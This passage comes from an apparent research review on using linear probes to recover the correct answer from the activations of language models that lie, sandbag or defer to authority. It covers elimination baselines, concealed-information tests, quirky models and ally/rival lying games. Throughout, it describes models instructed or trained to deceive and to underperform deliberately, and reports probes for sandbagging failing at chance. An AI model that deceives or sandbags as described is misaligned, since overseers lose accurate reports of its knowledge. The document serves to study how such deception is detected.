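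Randomizing the letters doesn't hide the choice. The reversed ranking in Jayabahu's ally-and-rival game appeared even though the letters standing for 0 and 1 changed at random from trial to trial.

The closest thing to a direct test reads the activations at each answer option. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the Concealed Information Test, a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto recorded the residual stream at the last token of each option, using questions that the model answered correctly when it had no reason to conceal anything. For each question, Dingeto subtracted the mean vector of the wrong options from the vector of the correct one, then averaged these differences over questions to get a single direction w. On a new question, the readout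 picks the option whose vector x_j gives the largest w · x_j.

Dingeto then instructed eight models from five families to answer against what they knew. The readout identified the concealed answer with 70% to 87% accuracy, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models didn't know. The readout's candidates included the asserted option, which was wrong on every concealed trial, so dropping it could only have raised the accuracy. Even 70% is more than twice the elimination baseline of 33%.

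A control in the same paper probably caught elimination at work. With two options, a probe fitted and tested on lies scored 0.985. Dingeto attributes this to the probe reading the output and negating it. When Dingeto fitted the probe on honest trials and tested it on lies, it dropped to chance, while the readout for questions with more than two options survived the same change. (A probe that read only the output should have dropped to zero, so the two-option probe had presumably picked up something else as well.)

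Fitting on honest trials is a strong safeguard against elimination, because a probe that relies on the asserted option then learns to follow it.

Reading at the options has its own weakness. A language model's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token. If the instruction to lie comes after the options, the activations at the options are the same as in an honest run, and the readout will find the correct answer whatever the model goes on to say. Dingeto's test on a model trained to underperform avoids this problem, because training can change the activations at every token. A direction fitted on the original model while it answered honestly found the trained model's concealed answers 82% of the time, compared with 30% for a baseline that used only the option texts. It is hard to see how elimination could produce that result.

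### Removing the text that states the answer

When a model writes its answer freely, researchers often read the activations at or after the answer, where a probe can draw on the visible text. Villuri and colleagues found that in this setting, a baseline using ten features of the answer text matched or beat activation probes when they transferred both to new data. Researchers therefore have to remove the text, or at least control for it, before claiming hidden knowledge.

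Probes can perform much worse when revealing text is removed. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, for instance in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, cut the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and the bias probe had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74.

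An AUROC of 0.51 is practically chance, so this is a serious result for anyone who hopes to catch sandbagging with a probe. It is weaker evidence about hidden knowledge, because the probes detected behaviours rather than correct options and the last comparison changed the model as well as the text. Even so, a high score on a knowledge probe can also come from information that the model or the prompt has already stated.

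*The Illusion of Intent*, also from ICML 2026, reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words are removed. The paper concludes that the probes relied on surface cues. That is probably right, but an AUROC so far below 0.5 means the ranking was strongly reversed, so the edited prompts still contained something the probe responded to.

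Reasoning can still reveal a model's answer after the sentences stating that answer are removed. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave language models previously written reasoning about multiple-choice questions and asked for the final answer. In one configuration, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. In another, they removed every sentence that declared the answer, which made up 3% to 11% of the words depending on the benchmark. Accuracy showed no significant change on two benchmarks and fell by about half a percentage point on the third. If a model has argued for one option over several paragraphs, a linear probe could probably still identify that option after the sentence stating it was removed.

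The choice of tokens also affects the result. *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment that did nearly the opposite of masking by replacing 912 responses to sandbagging prompts with a fixed sentence that kept only the selected answer. This raised the AUROC for deception from 0.221 to 0.428 for a probe that averaged activations over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 for a second probe that averaged over the last four tokens. According to the post, the last few tokens can still reflect everything before them, so leaving tokens out of the average doesn't remove their influence. To do that, the researcher has to delete them from the text and run the model again.

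### Projecting the choice out of the activations

The remaining procedure edits the activations directly. The researcher trains a probe to predict the asserted option and then removes the directions that it uses. For a single direction u of length 1, this means replacing h with

h' = h − (u · h)u

after which u · h' is zero. The researcher repeats this for the other directions, and then trains a new probe for the correct answer on what remains.

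If no linear probe can read the asserted option from h', none can rule it out, so elimination alone gives 25% accuracy on four-option wrong-answer trials. Accuracy above 25% must come from something else, though this could still be the model's scores for the other options.

The projection may not remove all information about the asserted option, because a model can encode its choice in many directions. Jayabahu projected out the direction that separates the two answer tokens in the unembedding and refitted the probes. One AUROC stayed at 0.000 and another went from 0.998 to 0.997. The direct check is to train another probe to predict the asserted option from h'. If that probe beats chance, more directions need to be projected out.

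A similar problem would arise with Dingeto's direction w. It is almost at right angles to the output direction for the option letters (cosine 0.01), so projecting out that output direction would hardly change w, even though w affects the answer. When Dingeto added w to the activations at a wrong option, Gemma-2-9B chose that option on 18.9% of questions, against 0.5% for random directions and none for the letter's output direction.

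The projection may also remove too much. If the model is right on 90% of the questions used to find the directions, the asserted option is also the correct option on those questions. Directions that predict one will largely predict the other, so the projection may delete a real truth signal. A drop to 25% therefore wouldn't prove that the original probe relied on elimination.

Using only wrong-answer trials doesn't quite solve this. Suppose the activations are the sum of one vector for the asserted option and another for the correct option. In wrong-answer trials, the asserted option is never the correct one. If errors are uniform, the average difference between "Earth" trials and "Mars" trials therefore includes the difference between the correct-option vectors for Earth and Mars, with the sign reversed. With k options, this term has 1/(k − 1) of its full strength, or a third for four options.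 To cancel it, the researcher can include right-answer trials and weight the data so that every pairing of asserted and correct option counts equally.

Holding the asserted option constant may be simpler than altering the activations. The researcher takes only the wrong-answer trials on which the model answers B, and trains a probe to choose among A, C and D. The asserted option is the same on every trial, so it carries no information, and chance is 33% if errors are uniform. But splitting 1,000 wrong-answer trials by letter leaves about 250 for each, which roughly doubles the standard error to 3 percentage points. Lu uses a milder version that keeps all the data together and adds a separate constant for each answer letter, so that differences between letters aren't mistaken for knowledge.

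## What changes when there are fewer or more options?

The gain from elimination shrinks as the number of options, k, grows. The table compares blind guessing with pure elimination on wrong-answer trials, again assuming uniform errors. The last column gives the number of trials at which an eliminating probe's expected score is two standard errors above 1/k.

| Options | Guessing, 1/k | Elimination, 1/(k − 1) | Gain in points | Trials |
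|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50 | 4 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 | 32 |
| 4 | 25% | 33.3% | 8.3 | 108 |
| 10 | 10% | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2,916 |

With k options, eliminating one wrong option raises chance accuracy from 1/k to 1/(k − 1), a gain of 1/(k(k − 1)). It takes 4(k − 1)³ errors for this gain to look statistically significant. That is 32 errors with three options and almost 3,000 with ten, so a researcher who uses a baseline of 10% instead of 11.1% for ten options will rarely draw the wrong conclusion.

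### Two options and a model that always lies

If a model lies on every question of a two-option test, a probe that eliminates the model's answer and a probe that reads the correct option from the activations both score 100%. Because they agree on every question, testing them on more questions of the same kind can't distinguish them.

With two options, adding questions that the model answers honestly would distinguish a probe that reads the model's knowledge from one that eliminates the asserted option, because the eliminating probe gets all of those questions wrong. Also detecting when the model lies would not let a linear probe correct these errors. The correct option is the asserted one when the model is honest and the other one when it lies, which is an "exclusive or" function. No linear probe can compute this function from one direction for the asserted option and another for lying.

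Cacioli notes that two options are best for a different purpose, the clinical argument that infers knowledge from reliably wrong answers. A guesser gets 20 two-option questions all wrong about once in a million attempts, but gets 20 ten-option questions all wrong 12% of the time. Anyone who knows that one of two options is wrong also knows that the other is right. A long run of wrong answers to two-option questions is therefore evidence of knowledge, even without a probe, unless the prompt dictated those answers.

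### A score corrected for elimination

To compare probes with the elimination baseline, we can rescale accuracy so that pure elimination scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/(k − 1)) / (1 − 1/(k − 1))

A probe that is right on 60% of four-option wrong-answer trials scores (0.600 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.40. The usual correction for guessing, which uses 1/k instead of 1/(k − 1), would give 0.47. If the probe identifies the correct answer on some trials and only eliminates on the rest, the corrected score is the share of trials on which it identifies the correct answer. At k = 4, a guessing probe scores −0.125 and a following probe scores −0.5.

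The score is undefined at k = 2 because its denominator is zero. Even a perfect probe gives 0/0, since ruling out the asserted option already identifies the correct one. The score also gets noisier as k approaches 2, because the division multiplies the standard error of the accuracy by (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is 1.5 for four options and 2 for three. If the model's errors have a pattern, the best accuracy achievable from the asserted option alone should replace 1/(k − 1). With four options, a probe at 60% accuracy would then score 0 instead of 0.40 against the model that asserts the next letter on 60% of trials.

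A positive score means that the probe used information besides the asserted option, but that information can be crude. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) showed people a grid of 49 symbols for half a second and asked them to name the most frequent one. One of six symbols appeared 14 times and the other five appeared 7 times each. After some of their errors, people could guess again, and 29.6% of these second guesses were right, compared with the 20% expected from elimination alone. A model of someone with access to the evidence for all six symbols predicted 40.9%. Remembering a single random symbol from the grid, other than the one already named, would be more than enough to explain the excess over 20%, because it would make the second guess right 14/42, or 33.3%, of the time.

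### Why accuracy falls as options are added

If a probe scored 50% with three options, 33% with four and 11% with ten, the obvious explanation would be that it rules out one wrong option and guesses among the rest, which gives an accuracy of 1/(k − 1) with k options. Varying k and checking accuracy against this formula is not a reliable test for elimination, though, because fewer options make a question easier for anyone with partial knowledge. A probe with a real truth signal therefore also gets better as k falls.

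Yeon and Rahnev measured this effect in people. Their subjects were right 50.5% of the time when they chose among all six symbols, and 71.6% of the time when they chose between the correct symbol and one other. They saw the same kind of grid in both cases, and in the second they learned which two symbols they had to choose between only after the grid had disappeared.

Signal detection theory gives a formula for such curves. In the version in *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?*, each option produces a noisy value, the correct option's value is higher by s on average, and the chooser takes the largest:

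accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x − s) dx

Here φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative version, so the integral is the chance that all k − 1 other options are lower, averaged over the correct option's possible values. With the signal strength s fixed at one standard deviation of the noise, accuracy is 76% for two options, 63% for three, 55% for four and 34% for ten. The corrected score doesn't fully remove the effect of k, since it is 0.27, 0.33 and 0.26 for three, four and ten options.

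A law published in November 2026 describes the decline in a working classifier. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, studied Laya, a small network that reads a text, a question and a list of options in one pass and returns a probability for each option. They built nested option sets, so that every larger question contained the smaller ones about the same text. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which they call logit accuracy, fell almost linearly in log(k − 1):

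ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a − c × ln(k − 1)

If all the wrong options were equally easy to confuse with the right one, the odds of a correct answer would be the odds against a single wrong option divided by k − 1, so c would be 1. In practice, a few confusable options cause most of the errors. The fitted c was between 0.68 and 0.88 for two versions of Laya on four pools of questions. With c = 0.75, a classifier that is right 90% of the time with two options would be right about 80% of the time with four and 63% with ten.

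When the law was fitted on up to six options, it predicted accuracy for seven to twelve options with an average error of 0.6 percentage points. It failed on a pool of 35 labels from five classification schemes, where its predictions for more than twelve options were off by 5 to 11 points. The evidence comes from one family of models and from synthetic texts, so the range for c may not apply to language models or to probes.

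In principle, elimination produces a different relationship between accuracy and the number of options. The table gives the accuracy of four idealised probes on wrong-answer trials, along with the average slope c between three and ten options.

| Probe | 3 options | 4 options | 10 options | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 33% | 25% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Eliminates | 50% | 33% | 11% | 1.38 |
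| Has a weak truth signal (s = 1) | 63% | 55% | 34% | 0.80 |
| Eliminates, then uses the weak signal | 76% | 63% | 36% | 1.15 |

The weak signal's slope of 0.80 is within the range that Khan and colleagues found. A slope above 1 would suggest that a probe is eliminating options, but the last row shows that such a probe may also be doing something else. The height of the curve is more informative, since 36% at ten options is far above what elimination alone can reach.

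With real models, changing k can also change the scores of the existing options. As Khan and colleagues added options, the gap between Laya's raw scores for the correct option and a fixed rival grew. In 22% to 38% of the errors on the full lists, the correct option had beaten every rival in a two-option question. A model may therefore get a question wrong with ten options and right in every smaller version. Because the errors at different values of k come from different sets of questions, a researcher who plots a probe's accuracy on errors against k is partly comparing hard questions with easier ones.

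Fewer options don't always help a language model. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on questions with a set number of options, then tested them on questions with the same number or a different one. Accuracy was highest when the numbers matched and fell steadily as the difference between them grew. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared questions with 5 and 11 options. Accuracy differed significantly for every model on one set of reasoning questions, but not for GPT-4o or the Llama models on a set of mathematics problems.

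### Which options count

The number of options can be a poor guide to how many are plausible. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) merged the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and asked models to match each question with its answer. Five four-option questions give a list of 20. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy the elimination credit, on the reasoning that a model that recognises the right answer should still find it on the longer list, while a model that had been discarding implausible options should not.

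On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 70.4% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The credit was 0.03 for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen. In both cases, the model itself eliminates options, rather than a probe.

The name is probably too strong, because a model with real but uncertain knowledge also does worse when there are more wrong options. If the law for Laya held here with c = 0.75, going from 4 to 20 options would take Qwen2.5-7B from 70% to 37%, a bigger drop than was observed. Ordinary uncertainty could therefore explain all of the credit.

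A control in the same study is more useful for probes. Eltahir and colleagues kept the list at the same length but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer to a question from another group. All eleven text models then scored at least as well on QuALITY as they had with four options, so the extra options did not lower scores when they were easy to dismiss.

If a question lists ten options and eight are absurd, the nominal elimination baseline of 11.1% is far too low. When the model wrongly asserts one of the two plausible options, a probe that detects the error and can also distinguish plausible options from absurd ones only needs to pick the other plausible option.

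### Two values among fifty candidates

The same problem arises when researchers count candidates that never appear in the prompt. In *Attention Deficits*, Karim and colleagues scored a probe on each trial over about fifty candidate words: the correct value, its competitor and 48 distractors. The probe recovered the correct value on 74% of the model's errors, against a stated chance of 2%. But the prompt assigned only two values, one to each variable. Anyone who knew those two values, without knowing which variable had which, would be right half the time by guessing.

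The present-set baseline is the accuracy of guessing among the K candidates that appear in the prompt, or 1/K. With two candidates, it is 50%. If the model's wrong answer is one of those two, eliminating it leaves only the correct one, and the baseline for the probe becomes 100%.

A linear probe can do this with a "present minus asserted" rule. Ordinary elimination needs only a direction d_v for asserting each candidate v. Suppose that the activations also have a direction p_v that gives 1 if v is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The probe computes

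score_v = p_v · h − d_v · h

The correct value scores 1 − 0 = 1, the asserted competitor scores 1 − 1 = 0, and each of the 48 distractors scores 0 − 0 = 0. The correct value always scores highest, although the rule doesn't connect it with the variable in the question.

The rule's accuracy would depend on which wrong values the model gave. If it gave the competitor on a share m of the errors and an absent candidate on the rest, the rule would score m + (1 − m)/2, since an absent answer leaves the two present values tied. This reaches 74% at m = 48%. Karim and colleagues don't report m, but they designed the prompts to make it high, inserting the competitor 12 times into the filler text to induce errors. They also attribute many of the errors to a bias towards recent values. The competitor was therefore probably the usual wrong answer, in which case the rule could have done better than the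 probe.

The training data also favoured elimination. Karim and colleagues fitted the probe on half of all trials, whether or not the model answered correctly, and the model was right on only 20% of them. When two candidates remain, a probe that rules out the model's asserted answer is correct more often than one that follows it if the model is right less than half the time.

None of this shows that the probe used such a rule. The rule would work only if the final layer encoded which values are present. With twice as much filler, the model was never right and the probe's accuracy fell to 39%, below the 50% achievable using only which values are present. That drop is also only weak evidence against hidden knowledge, because the probe had roughly eight training examples of each value (400 trials across about fifty values).

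In a second task, the prompt assigned one variable three values in turn, and the model had to give the first. The probe was right on 35.4% of the model's errors. This is slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three values and below the 50% expected from guessing after ruling one out, though it is well above the 2% baseline.

Karim and colleagues also restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens near the question. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, this raised correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The result shows that the model can report a value it has read recently, but not that the value was still in the activations when the model failed, because the restatement supplied it again. It would be better to break down the errors by the value the model named, and score the probe separately on those where it named the competitor and those where it didn't.

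### Six and eight values in the prompt

Presence and elimination help a probe much less when the prompt contains more values. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) listed eight pairs of a noun and an action, added 64 random tokens, and asked for the action paired with one of the nouns. The actions came from a pool of 25, so guessing from the whole pool gives 4% accuracy, but the study used the stricter present-set baseline of 1/8, or 12.5%, which comes from guessing among the listed actions. If the model wrongly answers with another listed action, ruling out that action raises the baseline to 1/7, or 14.3%.

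In the 14 models with enough errors to measure, probes found the correct action on about 32% of the errors on average, well above either baseline. The choice of baseline changes the conclusion for only one model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whose probe scored 13.8%. In a replication with four pairs, where elimination alone gives 33.3%, the probes for eight other models scored between 47.4% and 79.9%. Corrected for elimination, these scores range from 0.21 to 0.70.

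As a control, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that detected only which actions were present would be right one time in eight. The probes beat this in 15 of 16 models, by 37 points on average. But this control includes questions that the model answers correctly, so a probe that only follows the model's answers would also pass it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 51.5%, below the model's 57.1%. The result for Pythia-1.4B is much harder to explain by the probe following the model's answers, since the probe scored 71.4% and the model 25.9%.

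In a version with six pairs, they also pushed the model's activations away from the action it had named and towards the one the probe had found. Choosing among the other five actions at random would pick the right one only 20% of the time. The intervention corrected 63% to 67% of the errors in three models, but only 10% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Some of the corrections may have come from suppressing the wrong action, which left the model's second choice as its answer.

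In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed the same kind of task through the training of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public snapshots. With six pairs, the present-set baseline is 16.7% and elimination gives at most 20%. The table shows their error counts out of 400 trials at each of four snapshots, and how many standard errors the probe is above each baseline.

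| Training step | Model's errors | Probe right | Share | Above 16.7% | Above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 | 22.7% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 | 23.1% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 | 51.0% | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 | 82.7% | 29.2 | 25.9 |

At the first two snapshots, the conclusion depends on the baseline. The probe scores about three standard errors above the present-set baseline, which most researchers would call significant, but elimination could easily explain the result. Elimination can't explain the result at the last snapshot, where it would get about 54 of the 272 errors right and the probe got 225, for a corrected score of 0.78. An independent implementation found the correct action on 95.3% of the errors at the end of training.

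The probe is unlikely to identify the correct action from patterns in the model's errors. The study drew new nouns and actions for every trial, so the action the model names doesn't by itself favour any other action. The model might still tend to name, for example, the action just after the correct one in the list. But a linear probe could use that pattern only if the activations already combined the named action with the order of the list.

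In the same paper, Ravulapalli and Chadha tested four code models on the final value of a variable in a Python program. When the models were wrong, the probes' accuracy was roughly 28% to 37%. That is about three times the 10% chance rate over the whole vocabulary of values, but none of the four probes was clearly better than the present-set baseline, which gets about 31% by guessing among the values that appear in each program. If the models' wrong answers also came from the program, ruling them out before guessing would give at least 45%.

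The probe's success on Pythia-1.4B's late errors may still come from the model's own scores. In 78 of the 225 cases, the model gave the correct action at least one-sixth of the total probability of the six listed actions. A separate comparison in the paper also detected no advantage for the final activations over the scores on late errors.

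## Do models that lie still carry the right answer?

Studying whether a lying model's activations still contain the right answer requires a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Researchers have produced such models by fine-tuning them on wrong answers, rewarding them for lying, or asking them to lie. Most experiments use questions with two possible answers, so anyone who knows the wrong answer can infer the right one. A high probe score on lies therefore means little until we know which trials the researcher used to train the probe.

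### Models that err for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to label statements correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains Bob. In the addition task, Bob counts a sum as true if its first digit is one too high, so the model should call 24 + 37 = 71 true for Bob and false for Alice. In another task, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, Bob's label depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" or "never". The study used twelve tasks and eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

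Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer on Alice's prompts, then applied them unchanged to Bob's. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling, 0.89 on average, is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The floor, 0.53, comes from a probe that predicts Bob's labels on Bob's prompts, scored against the truth. Bob's labels are often correct, which keeps the floor well above zero. The best method recorded the activations twice, once with each possible answer appended to the prompt, and ran logistic regression on the pair. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, which implies an AUROC of about 0.85. Ordinary logistic regression on activations at the end of the prompt recovered 81%. When the probe was trained on only the easiest quarter of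 Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best method still recovered 75%.

In middle layers, the probes usually tracked the correct answer on Bob's prompts, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as it did at the best layer. Applying this rule requires no examples of lying, but they proposed it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better, so the 89% may be slightly too high.

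### Why honest training trials guard against elimination

Like other probes trained on honest answers, probes trained on Alice's prompts could learn to follow the model's answer but not to rule it out. A probe that only followed the model's answer would have an AUROC near 0 against Alice's labels on Bob's prompts where the two labels differ. Mallen and colleagues scored those questions separately, and the probes still agreed with Alice's labels.

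A probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels lacks this protection. Mallen and colleagues trained one, and on hard questions it reached 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice. Elimination could account for part of that score. On the multiplication task, for instance, predicting Bob's labels gives an AUROC of 0.21 for the truth, so reversing that prediction would give 0.79 without any other information.

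Of the twelve tasks, negation gives better evidence than arithmetic. Bob's arithmetic errors are defined by the true result, so the model can hardly make them without working out something close to it. The name also comes after the equation, so the model processes the equation the same way for Alice and Bob, and later tokens may just copy what it found. In the negation task, the name comes first, and the model could answer for Bob by looking for a few words without considering what the sentences imply. The best method still recovered 98% of the gap, which suggests that the model worked out the right answer even though it didn't need it.

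It is less clear whether this extends beyond quirky models. Mallen and colleagues changed the models only lightly and taught them just two characters, and they doubt that a model could keep a separate record of what every character believes at all times. They also ran the transfer in reverse and found that probes trained on Bob's labels didn't simply follow the model's output on Alice's prompts either. So the activations may carry some trace of both labels, whichever character is in the prompt. If they do, calling the correct label the model's "knowledge" is a slight overstatement, because the probe learned to find it from labeled answers.

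### One label with two names

Training a probe on honest trials can also cause the opposite error, making it look as if the model no longer carries the right answer when it lies. In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained on honest answers to an ally had an AUROC of 0.006 when Gemma-2-9B lied to a rival.

In a typical trial, the system prompt gives the access flag's value as 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the value, and supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters and their meanings change from trial to trial. Without the code, the model would answer with the digit, and the true bit, the prescribed answer and the output token would all be the same on ally trials. The changing code separates the token from the other two, so a probe can't decode the value from the upcoming letter alone.

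The code doesn't separate the truth from the prescribed answer:

| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the columns for the truth and the prescribed answer are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Training a probe on these trials therefore produces the same probe whichever column supplies the labels.

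On rival trials, the AUROCs of this one probe for the two labels always add up to one. The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so every comparison that counts for one label counts against the other. If ties count as half,

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu checked the identity at 751 combinations of model and layer and found it exact up to rounding, but it would also hold for a probe with random weights.

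The ally trials don't determine which of the two labels a probe will track elsewhere. Jayabahu showed this in a version of the game without the code, using Llama-3.1-8B with a system prompt that told it to lie to rivals. Two probes were trained on ally trials, one with the same wording of the instruction as the test and one with a different wording. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

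So an honest-trained probe is much more informative when it succeeds on lies than when it fails. Gemma's ally-trained probe succeeded in earlier layers, reaching 1.000 on rival trials. It started to fail around layer 24 of 42 and was almost completely reversed a few layers later. This agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found in middle and later layers. Elimination can't explain the early success, for the same reason as with Alice and Bob.

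Elimination also cannot explain why ally-trained probes still worked on the two models, including Mistral-7B, that gave every rival the same answer, because ruling out a constant answer reveals nothing about the bit.

### Training on honest and lying trials together

To fix this, Jayabahu trains the probe on ally and rival trials together, always with the true bit as the label. The truth and the prescribed answer now disagree on about half of the training examples, so a probe can't fit both. For the Gemma model whose ally-trained probe scored 0.006, the mixed-trained probe scored 1.000 at the final layer in all three training runs.

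This probe can't be doing simple elimination, which would get every ally trial wrong. It can't be combining the answer with the speaker's role in a linear way either, because the truth is once again an exclusive-or: it is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. To see why that rules out a linear readout, let a be the prescribed answer and r the role, with r = 1 for a rival. A linear readout of these two has the form

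score = αa + βr + γ

The true bit is 1 for an ally with a = 1 and for a rival with a = 0. Their scores are α + γ and β + γ, which add up to α + β + 2γ. The true bit is 0 for an ally with a = 0 and for a rival with a = 1. Their scores are γ and α + β + γ, which have the same sum. Because the sums are equal, the scores in the first pair can't both be higher than both scores in the second, so no choice of α, β and γ works.

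However, Jayabahu scored the mixed-trained probe on rival trials and didn't keep its scores on held-out ally trials. On rival trials alone, a probe can score 1.000 just by inverting the answer. The probes' weights are somewhat reassuring. If the mixed-trained probe were just the ally-trained one with its sign reversed, the cosine between their weight vectors would be −1, but at Gemma's final layer it is +0.53. We can't infer much more from the cosine, because it was 0.59 for Mistral-7B, whose ally-trained probe wasn't reversed at all.

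### Could the activations already hold the combination?

The proof covers only probes that have the role and the answer to work with. The layers of a language model are not linear, and one of them might also compute the product a × r. A linear probe could then use

truth = a + r − 2ar

This probe would combine elimination with lie detection, keeping the answer for an ally and inverting it for a rival. That combination equals the true bit on every trial, so no choice of labels in this game could distinguish such a probe from one that reads a surviving record of the truth.

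It is unclear whether models compute such combinations when they have no use for them. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong post, reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could recover the exclusive-or of pairs of features for which the model had no apparent use. One commenter suggested that a model may encode a feature slightly differently when another feature is present, and that a probe can pick up the difference. Another tried a similar experiment on a different model and found that probes for the separate features were over 90% accurate, but the probe for the exclusive-or reached at most 75%. A linear probe can get 75% just by computing "at least one of the two", which differs from the exclusive-or in one case out of four.

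A second version of Jayabahu's game happens to test this. Instead of stating the bit, the prompt might state that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is again an exclusive-or of two facts, which queue is longer and whether the rule uses "fewer" or "more". In Gemma-2-9B, probes at layers 8 and 16 read each of these facts with an AUROC of 1.000, but a probe for the bit itself scored 0.442 and 0.530, about chance. By layer 24, the bit probe scored 1.000.

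So Gemma's activations can contain two facts for many layers before they contain the exclusive-or of the two, even when the task requires it. In the original game, the mixed-trained probe reached 1.000 by layer 4. It seems unlikely that the model had already worked out its answer by then and combined it with the role to recover the original bit. A simpler explanation is that the activations still contained a copy of the bit. At the final layer, where the answer is certainly present, the bit could still have been recovered by combining the answer with the role.

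The inferred bit also gives a better argument against elimination, because the models lied about it unreliably. Gemma was instructed to deceive rivals but gave them a false answer on only 54.5% of trials. If zeros and ones are equally common, inverting its answers would give an AUROC of about 0.55 for the true bit, whereas the mixed-trained probe scored 1.000. Qwen2.5-14B lied to rivals on 63.9% of trials, and its probe also scored 1.000 in late layers. The chosen answer isn't enough to explain these AUROCs, even if the probe can also detect who is asking, though the models' scores for the two letters may contain more information than their choice does. Llama-3.1-8B answered allies no better than chance, yet its final-layer probe had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.96 on rival trials in two evaluations.

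### What the recovered bit amounts to

In the main game, the prompt contains the correct answer. A probe that finds the answer at the final layer may therefore be detecting a copy carried forward from the prompt, much as a probe can detect which values a prompt contains. Jayabahu considers this the most important limitation of the result and claims only that the bit remains linearly recoverable. A bit that the model has to infer is closer to what most people mean by knowledge, but all three attempts to train a model through rewards to lie about it reliably failed. The models that lied on practically every rival trial were therefore not the ones that had to work out the truth.

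Mixed training also used twice as much data, 700 trials compared with about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal amounts, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement from 0.006 to 1.000. More ally trials probably wouldn't have helped much, though, since each has the same ambiguity.

The probe also did not find a general direction for truth. When Jayabahu tested a direction learned from stated bits on inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on inferred bits reached 1.000.

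To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, Jayabahu added the mixed-trained direction to Gemma's activations at layer 32. In the model that lied on every rival trial, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation vector. In the version that lied on instruction, on rival trials where the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the mixed-trained direction and from 16% to 93% with the ally-trained direction. The mixed-trained direction had less influence on the model's answers, even though the mixed-trained probe reads the truth better on lying trials.

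Gemma must use the bit somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't reliably give rivals the opposite value. The steering result suggests only that steering along this direction, at this layer, isn't a good way to control that computation. Even the larger effect is hard to interpret, because Jayabahu pushed every trial in the same direction. A push towards answering "1" makes answers more truthful when the true bit is 1, even if the push has nothing to do with truth.

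### When a reversed probe looks like erased knowledge

With four options, the same ambiguity can make a probe's accuracy drop to almost nothing. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models medical exam questions, followed by a hint that someone thinks the answer is a particular wrong letter. The models followed the hint more often when it came from a board-certified physician than when it came from a first-year medical student. (A model that gives in to a confident doctor isn't exactly lying, but the problem for the probe is the same.)

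Joswin and colleagues trained probes for the correct letter on prompts without hints, then applied them to prompts with hints. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers, below the 25% chance rate. A nonlinear probe did just as badly. They conclude that the hint erased the correct answer from the activations.

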